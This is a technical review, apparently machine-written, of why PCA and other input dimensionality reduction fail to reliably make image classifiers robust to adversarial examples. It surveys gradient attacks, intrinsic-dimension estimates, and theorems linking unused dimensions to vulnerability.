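# Why PCA and other dimensionality reduction do not reliably make image classifiers robust to adversarial examples

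## Adversarial examples, principal components and the redundancy explanation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In images, the change is often too faint for a person to notice, so a person still sees a cat when the neural network labels the picture a truck. Researchers first described this effect in neural networks more than a decade ago. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

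One explanation for adversarial examples is redundancy. An image consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but real images vary in far fewer independent ways. On this view, the spare dimensions give an attacker extra ways to alter an image and fool the classifier. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of data varies most, so keeping only those directions before the image reaches the classifier should remove most of the attacker's extra options. Researchers have tried this on images since at least 2017, but the gains have been small, limited to certain kinds of network, or absent.

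### Attacks and how to measure them

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on how its size is measured. Its l2 size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Its l∞ (l-infinity) size is the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the usual l∞ limit for small colour photographs is 8/255, about 3% of the range. Changing each of D pixel values by ε gives an l2 size of ε√D, so the same l∞ limit allows a larger l2 size on a larger image. A limit of 8/255 allows an l2 size of about 1.7 on an image with 3,072 values, and about 12 on one with 150,528. Each extra pixel therefore allows an attacker a larger l2 change under the same l∞ limit, whether or not that pixel is useful to the classifier.

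How well a defence works also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole classifier, including any projection in front of it. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on one classifier, here usually a network without the projection, and tries it on another. Transfer works surprisingly often, even between networks with different designs and training data. But a defence that withstands only transfer attacks may succeed because the attacker does not know about it. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, treat the unaware attacker as the weakest test of a defence and the white-box attacker as the strongest.

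Most attacks follow a gradient. During training, a network adjusts its weights to reduce a loss L, a number that is high when the output is far from the right label. The attacker holds the weights fixed and works out how each pixel should change to push the loss up. Three methods recur in the literature:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, adding or subtracting the same small amount ε at every pixel: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).
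- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and, after each one, moves the image back inside the permitted distance from the original (a "projection" that has nothing to do with PCA).
- The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, by minimising ‖x′ − x‖² + c·ℓ(x′), where ℓ shrinks as the wrong class overtakes the others and c is a weight that the attack tunes by search.

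FGSM and PGD limit the size of the perturbation in advance, so they suit measuring robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly when each may be perturbed up to that limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack suits measuring mean distortion, the average size of the smallest successful perturbation the attack finds for each input. A larger mean distortion indicates a more robust classifier. Both measures can overstate robustness because no attack can search every possible perturbation, and a better attack may lower them.

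A percentage increase in mean distortion also has to be judged against the starting value. Carlini and Wagner's attack on undefended networks needed a mean l2 distortion of 2.05 for handwritten digits and only 0.169 for small colour photographs. One defence raised the figure for photographs by 34%, but the altered photographs still looked identical to the originals.

A more misleading error is gradient masking, where a classifier looks robust only because its gradients do not guide the attack. Carlini and Wagner met a similar problem with a detector that flagged an image as adversarial when a randomised network gave unstable answers. Their first white-box attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the adversarial images, because the detector's formula used the network's output probabilities. These range over several orders of magnitude, so no value of c could balance the two terms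 the attack minimised. A reworked attack got past the detector. Any report that a projection has made a network robust may likewise reflect a flaw in the attack.

The standard for judging a defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated as it trains. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) defined it as finding the weights that minimise the average loss, where the loss on each image is the worst that any permitted perturbation can cause. They approximated this worst-case loss with PGD. They had some reason to trust the approximation, since 100,000 runs from random starting points around the same image ended at very similar losses. Their networks had a robust accuracy of more than 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs. By contrast, a network with ordinary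 training that Salvatore and colleagues tested classified 94.78% of unaltered photographs correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255.

### Principal component analysis

PCA begins by subtracting the average image x̄ from every image, which centres the data. The next step is the covariance matrix:

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

For images with 784 pixels, the covariance matrix C has 784 rows and 784 columns, and each entry measures how strongly two pixels vary together. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C stretches without turning. They are perpendicular to one another, and the eigenvalue λ of each one equals the variance of the data along it. The k components with the largest eigenvalues are the leading components.

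PCA does not itself determine k, the number of components to keep. A common rule is to keep the fewest components whose eigenvalues add up to some share of the total, often 90%. Alemany and Pissinou (2020), in *The Dilemma Between Data Transformations and Adversarial Robustness*, used a threshold of this kind on recordings from body sensors and arrived at 11 dimensions out of 22. The participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², gives a rough count without a threshold. It equals 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and D if the variance is spread evenly over D directions. Another option is to choose k by measuring the classifier's accuracy. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner's networks reached at least 97% accuracy with more than 25 components. A smaller k leaves the attacker fewer directions to use, but if k is too small, the classifier also loses information it needs.

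One way to use the components is to replace the pixels with k numbers as the classifier's input. If V is the matrix whose columns are the k leading components, these numbers are z = Vᵀ(x − x̄). *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) proposed the first PCA defence of this kind. The k numbers don't preserve the image's spatial layout. A fully connected network can still use them, because every unit in its first layer receives every input number, but a convolutional network needs the layout because it slides small filters over neighbouring pixels.

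Project-and-reconstruct solves this by projecting the image onto the k leading components and then mapping it back to pixels, which gives x̂ = x̄ + Vz. The output has the original height and width, but it can differ from the average image only along those k directions.

PCA does not use labels. It ranks directions by how much the images vary along them, but a direction with little variance may still help distinguish two classes.

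### How many dimensions images use

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers per image. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows clothing. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs from ten classes, such as aeroplanes and trucks, at 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers per image. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which networks commonly take in at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per image. Results on MNIST need some caution because Carlini and Wagner found that defences with a modest effect there often did nothing on CIFAR-10.

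The ambient dimension is the number of input coordinates, and the intrinsic dimension is the number needed to describe how the data vary locally. The dimension gap, or codimension, is the difference between the two. MNIST has an almost trivial example of this gap because pixels near the border are nearly always black. As a result, the last 74 principal components together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance.

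Estimating the intrinsic dimension of the rest takes more work. Most methods count neighbours. On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of data points within reach; on a plane it quadruples the number, and in d dimensions it multiplies it by 2ᵈ, so the growth rate reveals d. The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) and TwoNN both exploit this fact. Local PCA instead runs PCA on small neighbourhoods and counts the directions that matter there. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, applied all three:

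| Dataset | Ambient dimension | Local PCA | MLE | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 28 | 32 |
| ImageNet, dogs and churches, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| ImageNet, dogs and churches, 320 × 320 | 307,200 | 12 | 23 | 31 |

In the last two rows, the same photographs at a higher resolution have 25 times as many input values but hardly any more intrinsic dimensions. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had earlier obtained similar figures with the MLE in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*: 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for the whole of ImageNet. They checked the estimator on images from a generator with a known number of free inputs, and with ten free inputs the estimates settled around ten.

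These dimension estimates are uncertain. Local PCA gives a higher dimension for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, but the neighbour methods give the opposite order. Neighbour methods also tend to underestimate the dimension when it is high, because the sample size needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension.

Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, estimated the dimension differently, using an image generator trained to remove noise. Close to the data, the generator's corrections point straight back towards the data, so the data vary in the directions the corrections never take. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that this method gives 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic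 Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on the digit 1 alone. Seven gave between 8 and 16 dimensions, and the eighth gave 85. Fashion-MNIST probably has a higher dimension than MNIST, since *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) estimates it at about 40 even after shrinking the images to 12 by 12 pixels.

For the redundancy explanation the disagreement hardly matters. Even at 152 dimensions, a handwritten 9 leaves more than 600 of its 784 unused.

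A dataset can have a low intrinsic dimension and still spread over many principal components. Stanczuk and colleagues give an extreme example, the curve (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t) in 100-dimensional space. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because the single number t fixes the position of any point on it, but a linear method related to PCA estimated the dimension as 98. Reducing the curve to one principal component would destroy it, and keeping 98 of the 100 would remove almost nothing.

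### The dilemma

Unused dimensions can make a classifier fragile because training determines the boundary between two classes only where there are images. Elsewhere the boundary is an extrapolation, and it may pass very close to the data without causing any training or test errors. Researchers call directions along which the data vary on-manifold and directions leading away from the data off-manifold. A small off-manifold change can move an image across the network's boundary while a person still sees the same digit. Haldar and colleagues proved a version of this for small networks and showed that the required change shrinks as the dimension gap grows.

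Salvatore and colleagues found direct evidence that networks leave these directions unconstrained. They started from random noise and altered it until a standard CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a given class with more than 90% confidence. Repeating this many times gave them a sample of the images the network classifies as, for example, a cat. By the participation ratio, the sample filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. This supports the redundancy explanation, but it doesn't show whether deleting dimensions from the input would make a network robust.

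Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that theory and experiment both indicate that redundant dimensions cause vulnerability, but that the inverse "doesn't seem to hold in practice": reducing the dimension does not bring the expected robustness.

Haldar and colleagues expected a classifier trained without the redundant dimensions to resist small perturbations because ordinary training, if it runs for long enough, tends towards a maximum-margin classifier, one whose boundary stays as far as possible from the training data. This reasoning is open to challenge, since Frei and co-workers had proved that this tendency does not produce the most robust network available. Haldar and colleagues reply that the attacks in that proof are large enough for a person to notice.

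The two references they cite do not fully support the practical half of the dilemma. Alemany and Pissinou used sensor recordings and a recurrent network, which is designed for sequences, and their results were better or worse depending on the number of components. *PCA as a defense against some adversaries* (Gupte, Banburski and Poggio, 2022) applied PCA within each ImageNet photograph separately and tested only attackers unaware of the defence. The defence worked very well against the Carlini-Wagner attack and much less well against FGSM and PGD. Neither study projected images onto the principal components of a whole dataset and tested that defence against a white-box attacker.

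More recent results are mixed. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reports that robustness improved with a variant of PCA whose components each involve few pixels. In *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), a PCA layer lowered both the ordinary and the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Haldar, Xing and colleagues published their paper in 2026 as *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, with an abstract that no longer mentioned dimension reduction.

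If the dilemma is real, one possible explanation is that the theory does not apply to images. Its theorems concern small networks and simple artificial data, and image classifiers may be vulnerable for reasons that have little to do with unused dimensions. In that case, adding or removing such dimensions while holding everything else fixed should leave robustness roughly unchanged.

Another possibility is that the theory is sound but PCA removes the wrong dimensions. Real images may lie on something as curved as the winding line above, so the leading components still contain many off-manifold directions and the discarded ones contain detail the classifier needed. If so, a non-linear method that follows the curve should succeed where PCA fails.

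The remaining possibility is that a second cause of vulnerability survives even a perfect reduction. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, report that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold but that on-manifold ones also exist. A network might rely on non-robust features, patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Haldar and colleagues suggest slow training as the cause. They call any low-variance direction "off-manifold" and argue that networks learn such directions too slowly to place the boundary well.

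The last two answers are hard to tell apart. If an attack confined to the leading components succeeds with a small perturbation, there may be a second cause, or the retained subspace may contain off-manifold directions that a linear method could not remove. Both can also be true. A projection might remove one real weakness but leave another, in which case robust accuracy against a strong attack would barely change.

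## Theorems that link unused dimensions to vulnerability

Three groups of researchers have proved results that connect unused dimensions with vulnerable classifiers. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell study how much of the space around the data a training set can cover (*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, 2018). Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, 2023) and Haldar and colleagues analyze what happens to a network's weights during training. To compare their results, let D be the ambient dimension, d the intrinsic dimension and g = D − d the dimension gap.

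### The arithmetic of unused weights

Suppose a classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and picks a class by the sign of the total. For one image, the total is 1, so its margin is 1. Another g inputs are zero in every real image, but each has a weight of 0.05. These weights don't affect the total for real images, so measuring ordinary test accuracy cannot detect them.

An attacker who changes each unused input by ε in the harmful direction lowers the total by 0.05 × g × ε. The label flips once ε exceeds 20/g, which is 0.2 for g = 100 and 0.029 for g = 700. The perturbation's l2 size is ε√g, so at this threshold it is 20/√g, which falls from 2 to 0.76 as g rises from 100 to 700.

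This example keeps each weight at 0.05 regardless of how many there are. If the weights instead shrink as their number grows, keeping their combined l2 length at 0.5, the attacker needs an l2 perturbation of 2 at any g. The l∞ size of the perturbation still falls as g grows, but only to 0.076 at g = 700. Vulnerability therefore depends heavily on how large the unused weights are after training.

### Space that the training images do not cover

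Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume that each class lies on its own smooth d-dimensional surface in D-dimensional space. A classifier resists perturbations of size ε only if it is correct everywhere within ε of each surface. This region, which they call a tube, has all D dimensions even though the surface has only d.

Training examples secure only part of the tube. Even an ideal form of adversarial training, which gets every point within ε of a training example right, guarantees nothing outside those balls. With n training examples on a surface of volume V, the share of the tube that the balls fill is at most about

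(2π/g)^(d/2) · εᵈ · n / V

and this tends to zero as g grows. The proof compares two volumes. Together the balls have at most n times the volume of one D-dimensional ball. The tube has at least V times the volume of a g-dimensional ball, because at each point of the surface it extends a distance ε in all g perpendicular directions. As g rises, the first volume shrinks faster than the second. For two flat squares of side 20 with 450 training examples and ε = 1, the bound comes to about 3.5% in 100 dimensions and 0.7% in 500.

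When coverage is low, training does not ensure that the classifier is right in the rest of the tube, though it may be. The same paper proves that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, can be robust whatever the gap. Moving an input straight away from a flat surface adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training example on that surface, so the closest example stays closest until one from another class is nearer. How densely the examples must cover the surface depends on the distance between the classes and on ε, but not on D. Unused dimensions therefore do not make every classifier vulnerable, and the harm depends on how a learning method labels the space where it has no data.

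Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that ordinary networks became steadily less robust as unused dimensions were added. They trained the networks on two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3 and 1,000 points on each, placed in spaces of increasing dimension. They then attacked the networks with FGSM and a version that repeats it in small steps. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled the same adversarial examples almost perfectly. Those examples were designed to fool the networks, not the nearest-neighbour classifier, but on circles sampled this densely the theorem shows that nearly all perturbations smaller than 1 cannot fool that classifier. The theorem gives no such guarantee for MNIST, where an attack designed for nearest neighbours did fool the classifier, although the altered digits had begun to look like the wrong class.

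They also measured the angle between FGSM perturbations and the directions perpendicular to the circles. With a gap of 10, 97% of the perturbations were within 10 degrees of a perpendicular direction, compared with about 41% of random directions. With a gap of 500, 93% were within 10 degrees, but this is weak evidence because nearly every random direction would be too in so many dimensions.

### Weights that training never changes

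Melamed and colleagues identify one way in which a network can get the space off the data wrong. They study a network with one hidden layer of m units:

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x)

Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The sign of N(x) gives the class. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ, which start at random values with variance 1/D. Each uᵢ stays fixed at ±1/√m. All the data lie exactly in a flat d-dimensional subspace.

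The proofs use the fact that gradient descent changes each wᵢ only by adding multiples of training inputs. Those inputs all lie in the subspace, so the part of wᵢ perpendicular to it never changes. After training, the network still has its random starting weights in all g unused directions.

The first theorem gives a lower bound on how steeply the output changes as an input leaves the subspace. With high probability, the gradient in the unused directions has length at least √(ag / 2mD), where a is the number of units active for that input. If half the units are active and almost all dimensions are unused, this is about 0.5. The bound decreases as the data occupy more dimensions.

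A steep gradient doesn't guarantee that an adversarial example exists, because units can switch on or off along the way. A further theorem therefore constructs one. The perturbation adds up the unused parts of the weights for units with negative uᵢ and subtracts those for units with positive uᵢ, or the reverse for an input of the other class. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each unit responds almost entirely to its own term. Units that favour the wrong class become more active, and the others do not. The l2 size is at most

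8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/a′) · √(D/g)

where a′ counts the active units that favour the wrong class. Up to its sign, the direction is the same for every input.

The output N(x) at the least secure training examples is modest because training nearly stops once this output reaches around log²D, where the loss is so flat that further steps hardly change the weights. The length of an image grows much faster, as √D, so the perturbation becomes small in comparison.

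The theorem describes scaling, and its conditions exclude any network that people would use on images. It requires g to be at least 32(m − 1) · log(m²D), which allows at most three hidden units with MNIST's 784 pixels. The data must also lie exactly in the subspace, but real images only lie close to one. Melamed and colleagues needed 153 principal components to capture 95% of the variance of MNIST and 216 for CIFAR-10.

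Their account does suggest two remedies, starting from smaller random weights and using L2 regularisation (weight decay), which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The data doesn't counteract this shrinking in the unused directions, so the leftover weights there shrink towards zero. On small artificial datasets, both remedies moved the decision boundary much further from the data in those directions.

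### Weights that survive full training

Haldar and colleagues object that leftover initial weights cannot be the main cause of the vulnerability. They rely on an earlier theorem by Lyu and Li about two-layer ReLU networks. As training time goes to infinity, each weight vector becomes a linear combination of the training inputs. If all the inputs lie in a subspace, the weight vectors do too, so they have no component in the unused directions.

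The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Lyu and Li's theorem concerns only the direction of the weights, whose length grows without limit. In Melamed's setting, the part of the weights in the unused dimensions keeps its original size while the rest grows, so its share of the whole tends to zero. But a real network may never get near that limit if training nearly stops at a modest margin. Haldar and colleagues accept that initial weights still matter in practice.

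Their own theorem has a different source of unused weights, one that full training preserves. The data form k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes, and an observed input has three parts:

x̃ = Mx + ζ + ω

Here x is the d-dimensional signal, and M places it in D dimensions without changing any distances. All members of a cluster share the offset ζ, a random shift with variance τ² per coordinate. The last term, ω, is small noise. The offset points partly out of the subspace that holds the signal, so each cluster lies on its own shifted copy of that subspace.

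Because each weight vector is a combination of training inputs, it splits in the same way. Let P₀ be the projection onto the signal's subspace and P the projection onto everything perpendicular to it. Then, for hidden unit j,

P₀wⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ [Mxᵢ + P₀(ζ + ω)ᵢ]

Pwⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ P(ζ + ω)ᵢ

where cᵢⱼ is the amount that training input i contributes. The first part, which Haldar and colleagues call authentic weights, contains the signal. The second contains no trace of x, and they call it volatile biases because it acts like an extra constant for each cluster. It does not disappear with longer training, since the offsets are present in the training data.

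An attacker can push along these volatile biases. The proof first shows that the network classifies new inputs correctly: an input has a large inner product with training inputs from its own cluster and a small one with the rest. It then adds up the perpendicular parts of the offsets, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. Moving far enough along this direction, or against it, overturns the output. The bounds on the size of the perturbation are

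l2: O( d / (c√(kgτ²)) )  and  l∞: O( d√(2 log 2g) / (cgτ) )

where c is the share of clusters in the smaller class and O(·) leaves out constant factors.

Under the assumptions, τ² shrinks in proportion to 1/D as g grows, so gτ² and the l2 bound level off, while the l∞ bound keeps falling towards zero. This matches the second version of the worked example, where the combined length of the unused weights stayed at 0.5. Much of the l∞ result is therefore arithmetic, because a perturbation of fixed l2 length changes each pixel less when spread over more pixels.

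The constants are even more restrictive than Melamed's. Two assumptions require the offsets to be long outside the signal's subspace but short compared with the signal. Even with two clusters, both assumptions can hold only if the signal has more than 90,000 dimensions. Estimates of this dimension for image datasets are mostly below 50 and rarely above 150.

Simulations suggest that the effect doesn't need such extreme conditions. Haldar and colleagues generated 1,000 points from a 100-dimensional signal and increased D. The attack strength that cut robust accuracy to 10% followed the trends the theorem predicts. As D rose, less of an unrestricted attack's perturbation lay in the signal's subspace. Smaller starting weights or weight decay improved robustness only slightly, which supports Haldar and colleagues' side of the dispute with Melamed. With D fixed at 2,000, a higher-dimensional signal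 made the network more robust.

### Adding pixels to real images

Haldar and colleagues then added unused dimensions to MNIST by putting a uniform grey border around each digit. A border three pixels wide raises the number of pixels from 784 to 1,156 but adds no information and leaves the distance between any two images unchanged. As the border widened, the l2 perturbation that fooled the network became smaller and then levelled off. Robust accuracy under an l∞ limit also fell on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Unlike the theorem's network, this one was convolutional, so it applied the same filters to the border and the digit and had no separate first-layer weights for unused pixels. Even so, these results are good evidence that useless pixels can make an image classifier with ordinary training more vulnerable.

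Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, asked whether the number of pixels itself affects vulnerability. They enlarged MNIST images by replacing every pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. The enlarged images have b² times as many pixels but no new content, and the l2 distance between any two images grows by a factor of b.

They proved that the best achievable robustness grows by exactly the same factor. A perturbation of l2 size ε on the original digits corresponds to one of size bε on the enlarged digits. Enlargement need not hurt robustness because a classifier could average each block back into one pixel, which divides the l2 size of any perturbation by at least b, and then apply the best classifier for the original digits.

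Ordinary training did not find such a classifier. It produced networks that were far easier to fool on enlarged digits than on the originals. Adversarial training reversed this pattern, and the results matched the theorem. Networks for 56 × 56 digits withstood perturbations about twice as large as networks for 28 × 28 digits did, and networks for 112 × 112 digits withstood perturbations about four times as large. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the greater vulnerability on enlarged digits came from a weakness in ordinary training rather than a limit imposed by the extra pixels.

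They also compared CIFAR-10 with digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, which gives each digit 3,136 inputs, about as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph. Networks for CIFAR-10 were still much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The dimension gap can't explain this either, because both datasets have intrinsic dimensions far below 3,000 and the enlarged digits have, if anything, the larger gap. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater complexity of the photographs.

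Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, consider the enlarged-MNIST test inconclusive because its setting is so simple. They instead shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks across three datasets, including many with defences, and measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The change needed consistently fell as resolution rose.

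Whether that makes the larger images easier to attack depends on the measure. For one adversarially trained network on photographs of vegetable seeds, the figure fell from 0.000242 at 64 pixels a side to 0.0000432 at 400, while the l2 size of the perturbation grew from about 1.7 to 4.6. The l2 size would have reached about 10.8 if the larger photographs had behaved like Shafahi's enlarged digits at their limit. So the attacker needed a larger perturbation in total, but a smaller one relative to the image.

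Haldar and colleagues' own test on ImageNet has a similar complication. Networks that distinguished dogs from churches became more vulnerable as resolution rose from 64×64 to 320×320 pixels, but the attack limited the perturbation's l∞ norm, and the same l∞ limit allows an l2 perturbation five times as large at the higher resolution.

High dimension could also make classifiers vulnerable for a more general reason. Shafahi and colleagues proved that if each class spreads widely through the space of possible images, most of its members lie close to a boundary, whatever the classifier. Real classes are too concentrated for this theorem to apply. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put their measurements into its formula, the lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example was negative, so it guarantees nothing. They leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of networks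 explains their results. Concentrated data may permit a robust classifier, as in the nearest-neighbour theorem, but ordinary training may not find it.

### Redundancy as a necessary condition

In *One Bit Matters*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2018) make the stronger claim that adversarial examples can exist only where there is redundancy, and say they have proved it. If they are right, removing the redundancy would be enough to prevent adversarial examples.

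The first example is a tiny network that checks whether two binary inputs are equal. A third input, irrelevant to the answer, feeds into it through two weights, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1. Only setting both weights to zero, which makes the network ignore the third input, gives the right answer on all eight input combinations. Each of the other eight settings gets four or six combinations wrong, so a single irrelevant input is enough to cause errors.

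The general theorem treats a classifier as a feature extractor T followed by a decision rule. Features are sufficient if they keep all the information that the input X has about the label Y. They are minimal if no other sufficient features have a lower entropy H, which is the average amount of information in bits. Redundancy is then

R = H(T(X)) − H(T_min(X))

where T_min is the minimal version. The theorem states that if T is sufficient and the classifier has adversarial examples, T cannot be minimal.

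In their proof, Wang and colleagues build a new extractor, T′, that agrees with T on ordinary inputs but gives every adversarial input the features of an arbitrary ordinary one. They argue that T′ has lower entropy than T, so T was not minimal. This argument also requires T′ to be sufficient, which they never show. Giving a picture of a dog the features of an arbitrary cat could destroy information about the label.

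The entropy argument has a gap of its own. Entropy is an average over the inputs that the data distribution produces, and adversarial examples usually have a probability of zero under that distribution. Changing their features then leaves the entropy exactly as it was. (The proof also states that x log x always increases with x, although it decreases between 0 and about 0.37. This slip is repairable, because merging outcomes cannot raise entropy.)

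A counterexample shows that the theorem itself is false, not just that its proof is flawed. A classifier that labels every real image correctly could have its predicted label as its only feature. This feature contains everything about the label and nothing else, so it is minimal and has no redundancy. The classifier can still have adversarial examples, because a small perturbation in a direction that never occurs in the data can flip its prediction. Even a correct theorem of this kind would apply to the features inside a network, whereas PCA removes redundancy from the network's input.

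Wang and colleagues also estimated the entropy of networks' last-layer features on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that it fell as adversarial training made the networks more robust. This is a correlation, and adversarial training changes much else in a network. They also found that adversarial images compress less well than ordinary ones, but for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 the difference was tiny, 741.56 bytes against 741.36. They mainly recommend reducing redundancy, for example by lossy compression, but their theorem does not justify this.

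### From adding dimensions to removing them

Even when unused dimensions make a classifier more vulnerable, removing them may not make it robust. In the worked example, suppose that the weights on the inputs that real images use have a combined length of 2. An attacker who changes only those inputs can flip the label with an l2 perturbation of 0.5, and one who can also change the 700 unused inputs needs 0.42. Deleting the unused inputs therefore raises the required perturbation only from 0.42 to 0.5, which gives little protection. If the used weights had a combined length of 0.2 instead, the same deletion would raise it from 0.75 to 5. Deletion makes only the second classifier robust, because that classifier has a large margin within the data's own subspace.

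The experiments with added pixels have the same limitation. Cropping the grey border off a padded digit removes the vulnerability that the border added, and averaging the blocks of an enlarged digit recovers the original. In both cases, this leaves an ordinary MNIST classifier, which was already vulnerable.

The theorems also do not guarantee a large margin inside the signal's subspace. Haldar and colleagues bound the perturbation that an attacker needs there, and for a large gap, the l2 bound is comparable to the one for unused directions, or slightly smaller. They expect such perturbations to be visible to a person because the network's boundary should follow the human one wherever there are data, but this is an assumption about images that the theorem does not prove.

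PCA also may not remove the directions that the theorems describe. The attack in Haldar's theorem runs along differences between cluster offsets. The data vary along these directions, so PCA discards them only if their variance is low enough. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, the two circles lie in one plane, which PCA would keep. The radius is perpendicular to each circle and leads straight to the other class, so off-manifold attacks remain possible within the plane.

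A classifier can be vulnerable even when almost no dimensions are unused. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Each sphere's surface has 499 dimensions, so only one is unused. They proved a limit on the average distance to the nearest error, which depends on the classifier's error rate and not on its design. Networks they trained came close to this limit, so small perturbations could fool them even though they made very few errors on ordinary test points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell note that the training points covered these spheres too thinly, which deleting dimensions would not fix.

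Melamed and colleagues provide a more direct test on images. They projected MNIST onto 32 principal components, trained three-layer networks on the result and shrank the starting weights of the first layer by various factors. They then ran three kinds of PGD attack: inside the 32-dimensional subspace, perpendicular to it and unrestricted. Smaller starting weights made the networks harder to fool with perpendicular and unrestricted attacks, as their theory predicts. Attacks inside the subspace needed almost the same size of perturbation whatever the starting weights.

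## What a linear projection changes in a classifier

A linear projection before a classifier removes the part of a perturbation that lies outside the retained subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. Whether this makes the classifier more robust depends on how it uses the remaining directions. For linear classifiers, where the case for PCA as a defence began, most of the answer can be worked out algebraically.

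### Which perturbations get through

Let g be the classifier that receives the projected image and B the matrix that projects it, so that the whole system computes f(x) = g(Bx). B can be Vᵀ or, for project-and-reconstruct, VVᵀ. Adding a perturbation δ to the image changes the input of g by Bδ, so the chain rule gives

∇f(x) = Bᵀ ∇g(Bx)

Multiplying by Bᵀ always produces a vector in the span of the leading components, so a gradient attack on f automatically searches the right subspace. The attacker only has to treat the projection as one more linear layer. Because the gradient is exact, the projection causes no gradient masking of its own. Bhagoji and colleagues were trying to push the nearest adversarial examples further away, not to make them hard to find.

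Any perturbation is the sum of a part inside the subspace and a part perpendicular to it. B removes the perpendicular part but preserves the l2 length of the part inside, so a perturbation of size 0.5 along a leading component still changes the input of g by 0.5. The perpendicular part uses up some of an attacker's l2 limit without affecting the input of g, so the best l2 attack lies entirely inside the subspace.

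Independent random noise with standard deviation σ on each of D pixels has an l2 length of about σ√D, and projecting onto k components shortens it to about σ√k. Keeping 40 of MNIST's 784 components leaves √(40/784), or about 23%, of the length. An attacker can choose a perturbation inside the subspace, which keeps its full length, so a test with random noise can make a projection look far more protective than it is.

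Shrinking noise can still help randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. More noise can guarantee the answer against larger perturbations, but it also makes images harder to recognise. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, confined the noise to leading components, which let them use more of it in each direction. They kept 200 components per colour channel of CIFAR-10 and trained the smoothed networks on adversarial examples. When they required a guaranteed accuracy of at least 35% against perturbations of l2 size 1, ordinary accuracy was about 65% with PCA and about 50% without it. The version without PCA did better against very small perturbations. These results show that PCA can reduce the ordinary accuracy lost to another defence, not that it protects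 a network by itself.

### Why training gives a different classifier

The first layer of a fully connected network already multiplies its input by a matrix, so it could learn to ignore low-variance directions without a separate projection. Bhagoji and colleagues raise this objection and reply that ordinary training doesn't optimise for robustness, so it won't necessarily produce such a layer, whereas a fixed projection always removes those directions.

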